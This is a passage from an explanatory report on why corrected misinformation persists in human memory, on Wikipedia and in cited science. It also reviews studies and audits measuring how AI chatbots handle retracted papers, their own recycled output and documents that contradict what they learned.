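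Chan and Albarracín are right that the correction effect alone doesn't show how much of the misinformation's influence remains, and that publication bias may inflate the effect. Their defence of how others have cited them is less convincing. They recounted the 52 papers and found only six that misused the result, but they excluded a paper that called debunking "rarely effective at best" on the grounds that it had cited the pooled effect.

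The table separates the two comparisons, in standard deviations.

| Studies | Correction effect | Persistence effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | 1.14 to 1.33 | Large |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Not the question they asked | About 0.1 |
| Chan and Albarracín's data after the fixes | 0.39 or 0.48, depending on the method | 0.39 |

Separating them explains how a correction can work and still leave people relying partly on the original information, but not why persistence is about four times as large in one set of studies as in another. The topics probably matter, since Chan and Albarracín found that corrections work less well on politically polarised questions. Simmons doubts that even the separate averages mean much, because the studies differ so much, and the two runs of the fire experiment support his caution.

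The two camps agree on the main point, that debunking generally reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them. Two weeks after the exchange appeared, Albarracín and one of her critics, Briony Swire-Thompson, both signed a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association that reached this conclusion, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025).

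### What makes a correction work

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective if people had encountered the false claim several times, if it came from a credible source, or if time had passed before the correction. In the fire experiment, an immediate correction worked no better than a late one, but the late one came only a few pages further into a booklet. Over days, people can repeat a claim and draw further conclusions from it.

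Corrections worked better when they formed a coherent story, fit the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the original error. A newspaper is therefore well placed to correct its own mistakes.

The most useful technique is to supply a replacement explanation. Suppose a bank's shares fall and a website blames the chief executive's resignation. If a correction says only that the chief executive has not resigned, readers are left wondering why the shares fell. Adding that they fell because a regulator fined the bank gives readers another explanation. But the replacement has to be true. If nobody yet knows why the shares fell, offering a plausible guess starts another rumour.

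The consensus statement recommends explaining in detail why a claim is wrong, which it says helps too. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because the 2017 meta-analysis also linked more detailed debunking to stronger persistence of the misinformation. Perhaps writers give more detail when a claim is already hard to dislodge.

Other measures help somewhat. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that giving people a specific warning about the effect before they read anything reduced their reliance on outdated information but did not end it. Reminders of a correction make its benefits last longer, according to *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026).

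The experiment on dead fish suggests that a writer should also identify a doubtful source before giving its claim. Participants who did not yet know the accuser's identity believed the accusation about as much as those who had heard it from a credible journalist, and learning about the accuser later did not undo this.

Some claims may be easier to correct. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted claims keep affecting people's impressions of a person. The evidence may be mixed because such studies often present unrelated facts, so the false one does not explain anything else. Many routine recent claims may be similar. If a report that a footballer has changed clubs turns out to be wrong, readers can usually drop it without losing an explanation for something else.

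### What carries over to AI systems

AI models learn from text written by people who show this effect, and they retrieve more such text when they answer. The students who read the correction still wrote as if there had been paint and gas in the closet. If a model were trained on their answers, its data would contain the false claim many times, often without the correction. The model could then repeat the claim even if it has nothing resembling human memory.

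The findings also apply when an AI system writes corrections for people. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user. A chatbot that tells someone that a story is false should therefore also give the real explanation, if there is one.

The psychological causes may not apply to models. A model might repeat a retracted claim because its training text contains the claim more often than the correction, because a search returned only the old article, or because it imitates the way people answer such questions. Any of these could produce the same answers as the warehouse experiment without a gap in the model's account of the fire. They would also need different remedies, since a replacement explanation does not help if the search never finds the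 page that contains it. A later section discusses false claims stored in a model's weights.

Researchers could learn more by varying the story as Johnson and Seifert did. If a model blamed the paint just as often when the paint was across the street, the mere mention of paint would be a more likely cause of its answers than a gap in the story. If its answers changed with the paint's location, as the students' did, the model might still be imitating human writing.

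The method of these studies can be applied to AI models more safely than the explanations can. To find out whether a correction has worked on a model, developers should ask it what caused the explosions as well as whether the closet was empty. More than 90% of the students in the 1992 report remembered the correction, so a question about the closet alone would probably have missed their continued reliance on the corrected information.

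## How do early errors survive in documents?

An error can survive in documents even if every reader who sees the correction reasons perfectly. A correction changes one document, but the copies, summaries and citations that people made beforehand stay as they were, and their owners may never hear about the correction.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank's chief executive has resigned, then corrects the story the next day. By then two websites have republished the text, a blogger has summarised it and an analyst has cited it in a report. The newspaper can find the two websites by searching for its own wording, but not the blog post, because the blogger rephrased the story. Readers of the analyst's report would find the correction if they followed the citation, but the report still contains the error. If somebody then cites the analyst instead of the newspaper, the citation leads to the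 uncorrected report. Some copies have no citation at all, like the Huffington Post's repetition of CNN's mistake about the health-care ruling.

### Circular reporting: the wrong year for a watch

Sometimes a document that copied a claim is cited as evidence for that claim. In circular reporting, a claim seems to have several independent sources, but they all lead back to one.

In 2009, somebody put the wrong release year in Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, giving 1991 instead of 1989. The BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but Wikipedia's sourcing rules made it hard to overrule an article from a reputable news organisation. In 2019 KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, reported on the mistake, and editors then restored the right year, citing KSNV.

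The BBC article took the year 1991 from Wikipedia, so it added no evidence for that year. Readers could not tell this from the article, because news stories seldom say that a detail came from Wikipedia. The dates were a better clue, because an editor or a program can check Wikipedia's old versions to see whether a claim appeared there before its cited source was published. If it did, the source may have copied Wikipedia, though both could have used an older document.

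A deleted claim can return later with a source. In 2007 a Wikipedia editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor removed the statement in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source from 2011. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

A private joke can survive in the same way. *Brazilian aardvark*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the hoax, describes how Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, and his brother mistook coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. In July 2008 Breves added "Brazilian aardvark" to the coati article as another name for the animal. It stayed there for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses. In June 2010 the Independent, the Daily Express, the Metro and the Daily Telegraph used the name in stories about exotic animals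 living wild in Britain. A system that counted these as four independent sources would have rated the name as almost certainly genuine.

Repeating a claim about what something is called can eventually make it true, because a name becomes real once enough people use it, but repeating the wrong release year for a Casio watch doesn't make that year correct.

### How long do errors last on Wikipedia?

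The wrong year for the watch lasted about ten years and the aardvark error six, but famous cases are a poor guide to how long errors usually last, because errors removed within minutes rarely make the news.

Text can survive for years without anyone having checked it. On 18 July 2004, an editor added a true but trivial sentence to the article on Charles Darwin, saying that Darwin and Abraham Lincoln were born on the same day. Another editor removed it as irrelevant on 15 June 2010, over a third editor's objections. If an irrelevant sentence can stay on such a prominent page for almost six years, a plausible false one on a less prominent page could presumably stay longer.

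Retracted scientific papers allow a fairer measurement. Journals formally withdraw these papers, usually because of an error or misconduct, and each retraction has a public date. Researchers can therefore start with a list of retracted papers and check what happened to every citation to them, including those that editors fixed quickly.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, searched 824,079 revisions of English Wikipedia articles and found 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Of these, 336 mentioned the retraction from the start, and 608 were added before the paper was retracted. Editors added the remaining 237 after the retraction without any warning to readers.

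By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations that needed fixing and added a warning to 103. The other 278, about a third, remained uncorrected. The median time to a correction was 1,344 days, or 3.7 years, counted from the first day the paper was both retracted and cited in the article. The median ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences, and was 1,846 in the health sciences.

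These figures depend on a strict definition. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if it was removed or if the article's main text contained a warning. They did not count the marks that a program called RetractionBot adds to retracted papers in the reference list, since many readers never look there. Some of the 278 articles therefore did contain a warning, but only in that list.

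Editors made corrections faster after the bot had marked a paper, and also when the article had called the paper controversial from the beginning. They were slower when other scientists had cited the paper often, which is worrying because heavily cited papers probably influence more of what people write elsewhere. These associations don't prove causation, but the one with early labelling suggests that marking a claim as doubtful when it is first recorded makes it easier to fix later.

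Wikipedia's pandemic coverage showed that it has editors who can act quickly. But a retraction in a specialist journal attracts little attention, and nobody is responsible for finding the sentences that relied on the retracted paper.

### What scientists do with retracted papers

Scientists have more reason than Wikipedia's volunteers to check their sources, but they do not do much better. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) collected 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) mentioned the retraction.

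Retraction reduces citations. Most retracted papers get few citations afterwards, with a median of two, though one got 844. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of 250 papers, 240 of which had fewer citations after retraction than in a period of equal length before it. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because interest in most papers fades with age.

Notorious papers are an exception. In 2010 the *Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and 72% of the paper's citations between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged the retraction. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the share was 47.5%. A correction seems to spread well when the correction itself becomes news, but very few do.

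A claim can also spread through papers that don't cite its source. In 2008 a journal retracted a 2005 trial of omega-3 fatty acids because the data were falsified. Hsiao and Schneider summarise a case study that followed the retracted paper for years and found that only five of 112 later citations mentioned the retraction. The researchers then examined how other authors cited 35 articles that had described the trial's methods or results. In 23 cases, the citing text relied on information from the retracted trial without citing it. A program that compared reference lists with a database of retractions would miss those 23 cases. To catch them, it would need records of which claims depend on which (discussed in a later section).

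Even a careful reader can have trouble finding a retraction notice. In a 2020 test with a retracted omega-3 trial, only one of eight databases consistently led to the full text of the notice.

AI models are also trained on this literature. The passages that Hsiao and Schneider collected contain about 17 uses of retracted papers without a warning for every one with a warning.

### What chatbots do with retracted papers

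Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or seriously doubted papers, 30 times each (*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, 2025). None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or doubts, and 190 gave relatively high scores.

The model might have been able to identify the retractions but not mentioned them because nobody asked. To test this, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models that could not search the web whether 161 prominent papers had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 12%.

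The models often explained a "no" by noting that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. But authors write an abstract before any retraction, so it would look the same whether or not the paper was later retracted. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake about Maduro's capture.

Given the titles and abstracts of papers that were not retracted, the models made only 28 false accusations in about 48,800 answers. Even so, their answers are weak evidence of whether a paper has been retracted. A "no" was 85% as likely for a retracted paper as for a sound one, so it should barely change anyone's mind. A "yes" was roughly 260 times as likely for a retracted paper, but because journals retract only about 4 papers in 10,000, it raises the probability that a randomly picked paper was retracted only to about 10%. The models would probably do worse on less prominent papers.

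Asking all three models wouldn't help much either. They agreed on 14 of the retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Thelwall thinks their training data overlapped, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

Chatbots also seem to judge a paper by its author. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and work by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the other authors' work. Boldt's record is a good reason to check his papers, but it cannot show which ones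 a journal has retracted.

Some chatbots warn users about retracted papers, but not consistently. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that...?" ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them. The questions asked for those papers, so the mistake was not using them but omitting the warning, which happened in more than a third of the 74 answers. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but that doesn't show caution, because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

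In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why it was retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made specifically for research did not get all five correct for any paper. In the topic overviews, which resemble what a student might ask for, the tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning.

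Newer models may do better, especially if they search more often. But a search only helps if it finds the retraction notice, and developers need a way to measure whether it did. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, proposes a score that starts at 1 and subtracts the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted work without a warning. It also cautions that, because retractions are so rare, a system that cites broadly may often score about 0.998 without checking anything. A more useful test would focus on topics where many of the best-known papers have been retracted.

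### When AI models reuse their own articles

Chatbots also write documents that other models later read. In *When Generated Information Returns* (October 2026), Liu tested what happens to false claims over several rounds of this.

Liu took twelve facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington, for example, and the false version put it in Houston. Four models (Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) then wrote short articles for a general audience from a packet of twelve texts. Six texts gave the false version, two gave the true one, and two provided shared context. Liu varied the last two texts.

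Each model wrote two articles per round for five rounds. After two shared rounds, the experiment split into two branches. In one, the last two places held the model's own articles from the previous round. In the other, they held outside texts of the same length, three quarters of which gave the false version. The table shows how many of the 96 final articles in each branch contained each kind of statement, according to the main AI judge.

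| Content of the final articles | Outside texts | Own articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| The complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| The complete false claim, without a rejection | 70 | 74 |
| An endorsement of the false claim | 22 | 14 |
| An explicit rejection of the false claim | 15 | 18 |
| An endorsement of the true version | 25 | 22 |

When the models received their own articles back, complete false claims rose by 7.29 percentage points (95% interval, 2.08 to 13.54). Endorsements fell by 8.33 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 22.92 to a rise of 6.25, so the true effect could be zero. The changes were in the same directions with a second AI judge.

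The two results are compatible because a writer can repeat a claim without vouching for it. One article stated, "Most community posts place the event in Houston", and added that others placed it in Washington. This describes the posts accurately without endorsing Houston, but the next model to read the article can still repeat the false location. Across the four models, the number of final articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six of eight to all eight, while endorsements fell from two to none.

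The phrase "most community posts" also hides a counting error. The six false texts were copies of one account, and the two true texts were copies of another. A writer who counted each account once would have found one false account and one true one. Newsrooms use attribution to avoid vouching for a claim, but here the attribution made six copies look like a majority.

Some of the additional articles mentioned the false claim in order to reject it, which makes the overall rise less alarming. Claims left standing rose by only 4.17 points, with an interval that includes zero. Six of the seven additional articles with the complete false claim came from Kimi, while GLM and DeepSeek showed no change. The result may therefore reflect Kimi's behavior more than that of models in general.

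### Why cleaning up the old articles changed little

Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from past articles would stop it from spreading. The edit to the Houston article replaced "place the event in Houston" with "place it in one location", keeping the true location, the attribution and the number of words. GLM and DeepSeek then wrote new articles from either the original or edited articles, with the same outside texts as before.

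For the twelve facts, 35 of 48 articles written from the originals included the false claim without rejecting it, as did 36 of 48 written from the edited versions. When Liu repeated the test, both figures were 36. One GLM article written from the edited text again stated that most community posts placed the event in Houston. The model could still find the city in the outside texts, so the edit had removed only one of several sources for it.

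The test may understate the effect of editing. Only 28 of the 60 past articles, which included some on three extra facts, could be edited in a way that both checking models accepted. The other 32 were the same in both conditions but still counted towards the averages. For one of the extra facts, a false quotation, GLM repeated the claim in both articles written from the original and in neither article written from the edited version. The same happened when the test was run again, though DeepSeek showed this effect only the first time. Editing an old document can therefore work, but probably not while the same falsehood keeps appearing in new ones.

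Twelve facts are too few to show which kinds of claim are most likely to persist, and false texts outnumbered true ones three to one. Even without their own articles as sources, the models included the complete false claim 85 times out of 96, so adding those articles could not have raised the rate much. Liu also gave the models only weak clues about who had written each text, and told them to write from the material rather than check it. A newsroom's system might have better sources and stricter instructions. Repeating the experiment with six true texts and two false ones would show whether feeding the models' articles back to them also preserves an error found in only a minority of texts, which is closer to the situation after most corrections.

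## What do AI models do when a new document contradicts what they learned?

Liu's models had to write from the texts they were given. A chatbot answering a question can also draw on its training, and a page it retrieves sometimes contradicts what it learned there.

Researchers study conflicts between new documents and what a model has learned by first asking the model a question without any documents, to see what it can answer from its weights. They then ask again with a short passage that supports either the right answer or a wrong one, and count how often the model's answer changes. They need both kinds of passage because a test with only false passages would favor a model that ignored every passage, even though that model would also miss accurate news.

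### One false passage about old and new events

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran this experiment on six models with 3,629 questions about news events. One question was whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The right answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage named Julian Castro. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote all the passages in the style of news reports, without naming a source.

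About half the questions concerned events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The rest concerned events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer after reading a false passage. The ordinary prompt told the model that the passage might be wrong and to give the answer it believed correct. The checking prompt asked for more scrutiny, and the next part explains its results.

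| Model | Older events, ordinary prompt | Older events, checking prompt | Newer events, ordinary prompt | Newer events, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | Not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

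With the ordinary prompt, every model that took both tests gave more false answers about newer events. Much of the difference comes from what the models could already answer. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 answered 78% of the older questions correctly but only 4.6% of the newer ones. On the older questions, it adopted the false answer 33.1% of the time when it could answer correctly by itself, and 76.4% of the time when it could not. If those two rates also held for newer events, its overall rate there would be

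0.046 × 33.1% + 0.954 × 76.4% ≈ 74%

The missing knowledge would then explain about two thirds of the rise from 42.7% to 92.0%. By the same calculation, it would explain only about a third of the rise for o4-mini. Partial knowledge may account for some of the rest. A model that cannot name Biden's nominee may still have learned enough about 2020 to treat a particular name as unlikely, but it has learned almost nothing about an event after its cutoff. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and difficulty.

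It can be reasonable to repeat the only available account of an event, as the earlier lottery example showed. But when GPT-5.1 was given a passage about a newer event, it repeated the passage's answer 86.9% of the time if the passage was true and 92.0% of the time if it was false. This is a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so the user learns almost nothing about whether a claim is true from the model repeating it. For older events the ratio was about 2.2.

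The prompts also allowed only a bare answer or a code for abstaining. This ruled out answers such as "according to this article", which a newsroom would use for a single unconfirmed report.

### Why telling a model to check can backfire

Telling a model to check each passage before using it does not always reduce false answers. Lai and Huang's checking prompt asked the model to verify that the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and to abstain if it was not. It also told the model to use the passage as the main basis for its decision. On older events, all five models gave more false answers with this prompt, and o4-mini's rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%.

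A well-written false passage can pass this kind of check because it answers the question, does not contradict itself and reads like news. The best evidence against it is the model's own answer, but the prompt tells the model to rank that answer below the passage. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had correctly answered 72% of the questions on which it newly gave the false answer.

The checking prompt also lowered accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy on older events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. Sometimes a model failed with both the true and the false passage on the same question. For example, o4-mini was asked which caucus Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. With the ordinary prompt, it answered correctly whichever passage it saw. With the checking prompt, it abstained after reading a true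 passage about the America First Caucus, but accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false one.

The models had few correct answers to lose on newer events, and the option to abstain sometimes helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's false answers fell from 71.6% to 60.9%, but the model was more cautious in general and showed no sign of better judgement. Of the 247 responses that stopped giving the false answer, 243 became abstentions and only four became correct. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

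To find out which part of the prompt caused the false answers, Lai and Huang tested five models on the 902 most recent questions, telling them to prefer the passage without asking for a check. The models gave the false answer about 97% of the time. Switching to the checking prompt lowered the rate for all five, by 17.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick but only 1.8 for o4-mini. Checking therefore seems to help a little, while the instruction to prefer the passage seems to cause the false answers. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the exact effect of each part is uncertain.

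Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. On older events, this prompt recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that had turned false under the checking prompt, depending on the model. For GPT-5.1, it recovered 546 of 552. When the passage was true, accuracy stayed within one point of its level under the ordinary prompt.

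The warning helped much less with newer events, because the model had no knowledge of its own to rely on. On the 902 most recent questions, o4-mini gave the false answer 75.2% of the time with the warning, compared with 82.3% under the ordinary prompt. Telling it to settle on its own answer before considering the passage did not help, as the rate was 84.1%.

Telling a model to put its own knowledge first also carries a risk that these questions barely test. The fact that Biden chose Becerra in December 2020 won't change, so a model that remembers it can safely ignore a passage that names someone else. But the same instruction would have given a chatbot a reason to deny that the United States had captured Maduro. To measure that risk, researchers need to test models on facts that have changed since the models learned them.

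### Facts that change and facts that do not

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, collected such facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Their benchmark, WikiRecentChanges, contains 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as which team an athlete plays for, and a similar number of stable ones, such as birthplaces. Nearly all the models they tested had cutoffs before 2025.

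One of their examples is the baseball player Juan Soto. A model should accept a passage that says he now plays for the New York Mets, because players change teams. It should reject one that says he was born in Havana if it has learned that he was born in Santo Domingo. The earlier calculations about a footballer's club and birthplace lead to the same conclusion.

The table shows how six reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, responded to each kind of passage. A perfect model would score 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second.

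| Model | Gave the false answer about a stable fact | Gave the true new answer about a changed fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% |

The models that accepted the most real changes also tended to accept the most false claims about stable facts. Any fixed level of trust produces this same trade-off between gullibility and stubbornness. Only GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the six models, accepted real changes more often than false claims about stable facts, and by just six points.

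GPT-OSS-120B's 57.8% partly reflects gaps in its knowledge, not only poor judgement. Without a passage, it answered only 57.0% of the stable questions correctly, and a model that has never learned somebody's birthplace has little reason to reject the one it reads. But its accuracy fell to 33.6% after it read a false passage, so at least two fifths of its correct answers must have become wrong.

Wallat and colleagues found that whether a model could already answer a question had little effect on how readily it accepted a passage. In FutureBench, it had a large effect. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. The small DeepSeek model in the table went from 33.9% correct without a passage to 5.0% with a false one, losing at least 85% of its correct answers. It seems to have accepted false passages so readily that already knowing the answer could make little difference.

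To find where the reasoning failed, the researchers also had another AI model search the written reasoning for signs that the model had identified the conflict, identified whether the fact could change, and used this to decide. With false passages about stable facts, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned whether the fact could change in 79.0% of cases but used this to decide in only 3.5%. With true passages about changed facts, the figures were 90.9% and 62.9%. It often used the fact that players change teams as a reason to accept a passage, but hardly ever used the fact that birthplaces don't change as a reason to reject one.

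Qwen-3-8B usually failed at an earlier step, detecting the conflict in only 16.8% of the cases with stable facts, although the researchers had chosen the sample so that it could answer half the questions without help. Lai and Huang saw something similar when they asked o4-mini to explain its answers to 31 questions where the checking prompt had changed its answer from correct to false. In 27 cases, it repeated the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or a conflict. This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produces its answer.

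Simple prompts helped models answer questions about facts that had changed. When Wallat and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B today's date and its knowledge cutoff, its accuracy on these questions rose from 63.7% to 70.6%. It rose to 74.5% when they also asked the model to consider whether the answer changes over time. The two additions together raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.5% to 71.6%. But on questions about stable facts, GPT-OSS-120B still gave the false answer 57.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly worse than it had without the prompts.

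Wallat and colleagues describe the gains from adding the date as small and inconsistent. That is fair for the six models as a group, but it understates the 11 and 20 points that the two GPT-OSS models gained on changed facts. Adding the date could help a developer whose chatbot mostly answers questions about current office-holders and teams. It would not protect the chatbot from an invented transfer, though, because a false move is as believable as a real one once a model has learned that players change teams.

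### A disagreement between two datasets

In 2024, the DYNAMICQA benchmark found that documents change a model's answers less easily for changeable facts than for fixed ones, while the MULAN benchmark found the opposite. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies and confirmed each result in its original setting. They then applied each study's methods to the other's data.

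Whether Llama 2 Chat changed its answers more often for changeable or fixed facts depended on the dataset. On DYNAMICQA's questions, a passage led the model to change its answer for 57.7% of changeable facts and 72.5% of fixed ones. On MULAN's questions, the same measure was 79.5% for changeable facts and 70.4% for fixed ones.

DYNAMICQA's labels are the likely cause. DYNAMICQA treated a fact as changeable if Wikipedia's editors had altered it often enough, but 1,369 of its 2,495 changeable facts had an edit count of only two, one more than the fixed facts. Many of those edits may have corrected a mistake or swapped one synonym for another. A film's director, for example, does not change when an editor fixes the name. MULAN instead classified facts by type, which is closer to what mutability means.

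MULAN's conclusion is also uncertain. Its standard prompt began with the word "Imagine", so the test partly measured how well models follow a supposition. When Dey and colleagues repeated the main test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the mid-sized model updated changeable facts more easily than unchangeable ones (47.4% versus 37.7%). For the smallest and largest models, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other.

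This replication used only small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, but it still gives a good reason not to treat a figure such as GPT-OSS-120B's 57.8% as a property of the model alone. A different set of stable facts or a different prompt could change the figure considerably.

### Real documents on health questions

AI models wrote the passages in both FutureBench and WikiRecentChanges, and AI-written passages may be unusually persuasive. There is a hint of this in FutureBench, where four of the six models gave the false passage's answer more often than the true passage's on newer events, although they had learned neither answer. Gemini wrote each false passage to promote a particular claim, so these passages may have stated their answers more plainly.

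Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used real web pages instead. They took 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether mobile phones can cause cancer, from a research competition on health misinformation. Experts had already established the right answers from scientific evidence and judged which pages supported them. This gave 920 pairs of pages, each with one page supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. The pages averaged more than 2,300 words, much longer than the passages in the other tests.

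The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models, a small general model and a version of it with extra medical training.

| Documents | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Right page only | 97.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% | 91.1% |
| Wrong page only | 64.5% | 42.3% | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Right page, then wrong page | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
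| Wrong page, then right page | 81.1% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 79.8% |

A wrong page lowered every model's accuracy, so the problem also occurs with text that AI didn't write. But the prompt told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that always did this would score 100% with the right page and 0% with the wrong one. GPT-4o's 64.5% is therefore partly a result of not following the instructions, which was probably better for a patient.

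The rows with two pages are more informative, because no model could agree with both. GPT-4o answered correctly 94.5% of the time when the accurate page came first and 81.1% when it came second. The evidence was identical, so the order should not have mattered. In a chatbot that searches the web, the search engine may set that order, and it does not necessarily put the most accurate page first.

Medical training made the small model much better at resisting wrong pages. When a wrong page contradicted an answer that the model had got right without documents, Llama switched to the wrong answer 58.7% of the time and Meditron, the medically trained version, 31.9%. Meditron also became less confident when it read a wrong page, whereas Llama stayed almost certain whatever it read. Extra training in a subject does not always improve resistance, however. Zhang and colleagues tested two other pairs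 of general and medical models, and in one of them the medical version was worse at resisting wrong pages.

The overall scores should also be interpreted with care. The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than Llama, even when Llama had the right page. A page also counted as correct if it reached the right conclusion for a poor reason. One such page recommended green coffee for weight loss, so a model that sensibly distrusted it would have lost marks.

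### What journalists found in finished products

A chatbot can fail before the model receives a document that contradicts what it learned. It may not search, or it may fetch an old page. Audits of finished products capture all these failures together, and the results don't always show which one occurred.

The largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 standard questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, including poor sourcing in 31% of all answers and inaccuracy in 20%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still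 cited the 45% and 31% figures in July 2026. By then, 10% of respondents to the survey for the Reuters Institute's annual news report were using chatbots for news.

The 45% includes sourcing problems, so it is not a rate of false statements. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, but it was about as accurate as the other three. The 20% for inaccuracy is more comparable to the experiments' results, although it also includes misquotations.

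Out-of-date answers were among the most common errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that the pope was Francis, who had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer and cited a Wikipedia page about him, so a failure to search cannot explain its error. It had the new information but did not revise its claim about who was pope.

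Gemini also made the same mistake that ChatGPT later made about Caracas. When Finland's public broadcaster asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini said this had not happened and suggested, "You might be confusing this with a sci-fi movie". The astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

Questions about fast-moving stories caused the most trouble. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, so the toll was no longer changing quickly. But the web still held reports from many different days, and Finnish reviewers noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different times into one account.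 (The next section deals with documents that were accurate when someone wrote them.)

The audit has its own weaknesses. Journalists judged how chatbots had treated their own employers' work, and broadcasters have a commercial interest in the result. The questions also asked the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. This could have made the sourcing worse by directing chatbots to a site that had no suitable article. It is harder to see how it could have caused chatbots to present the dead pope as the current one.

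### Would newer models with live search do better?

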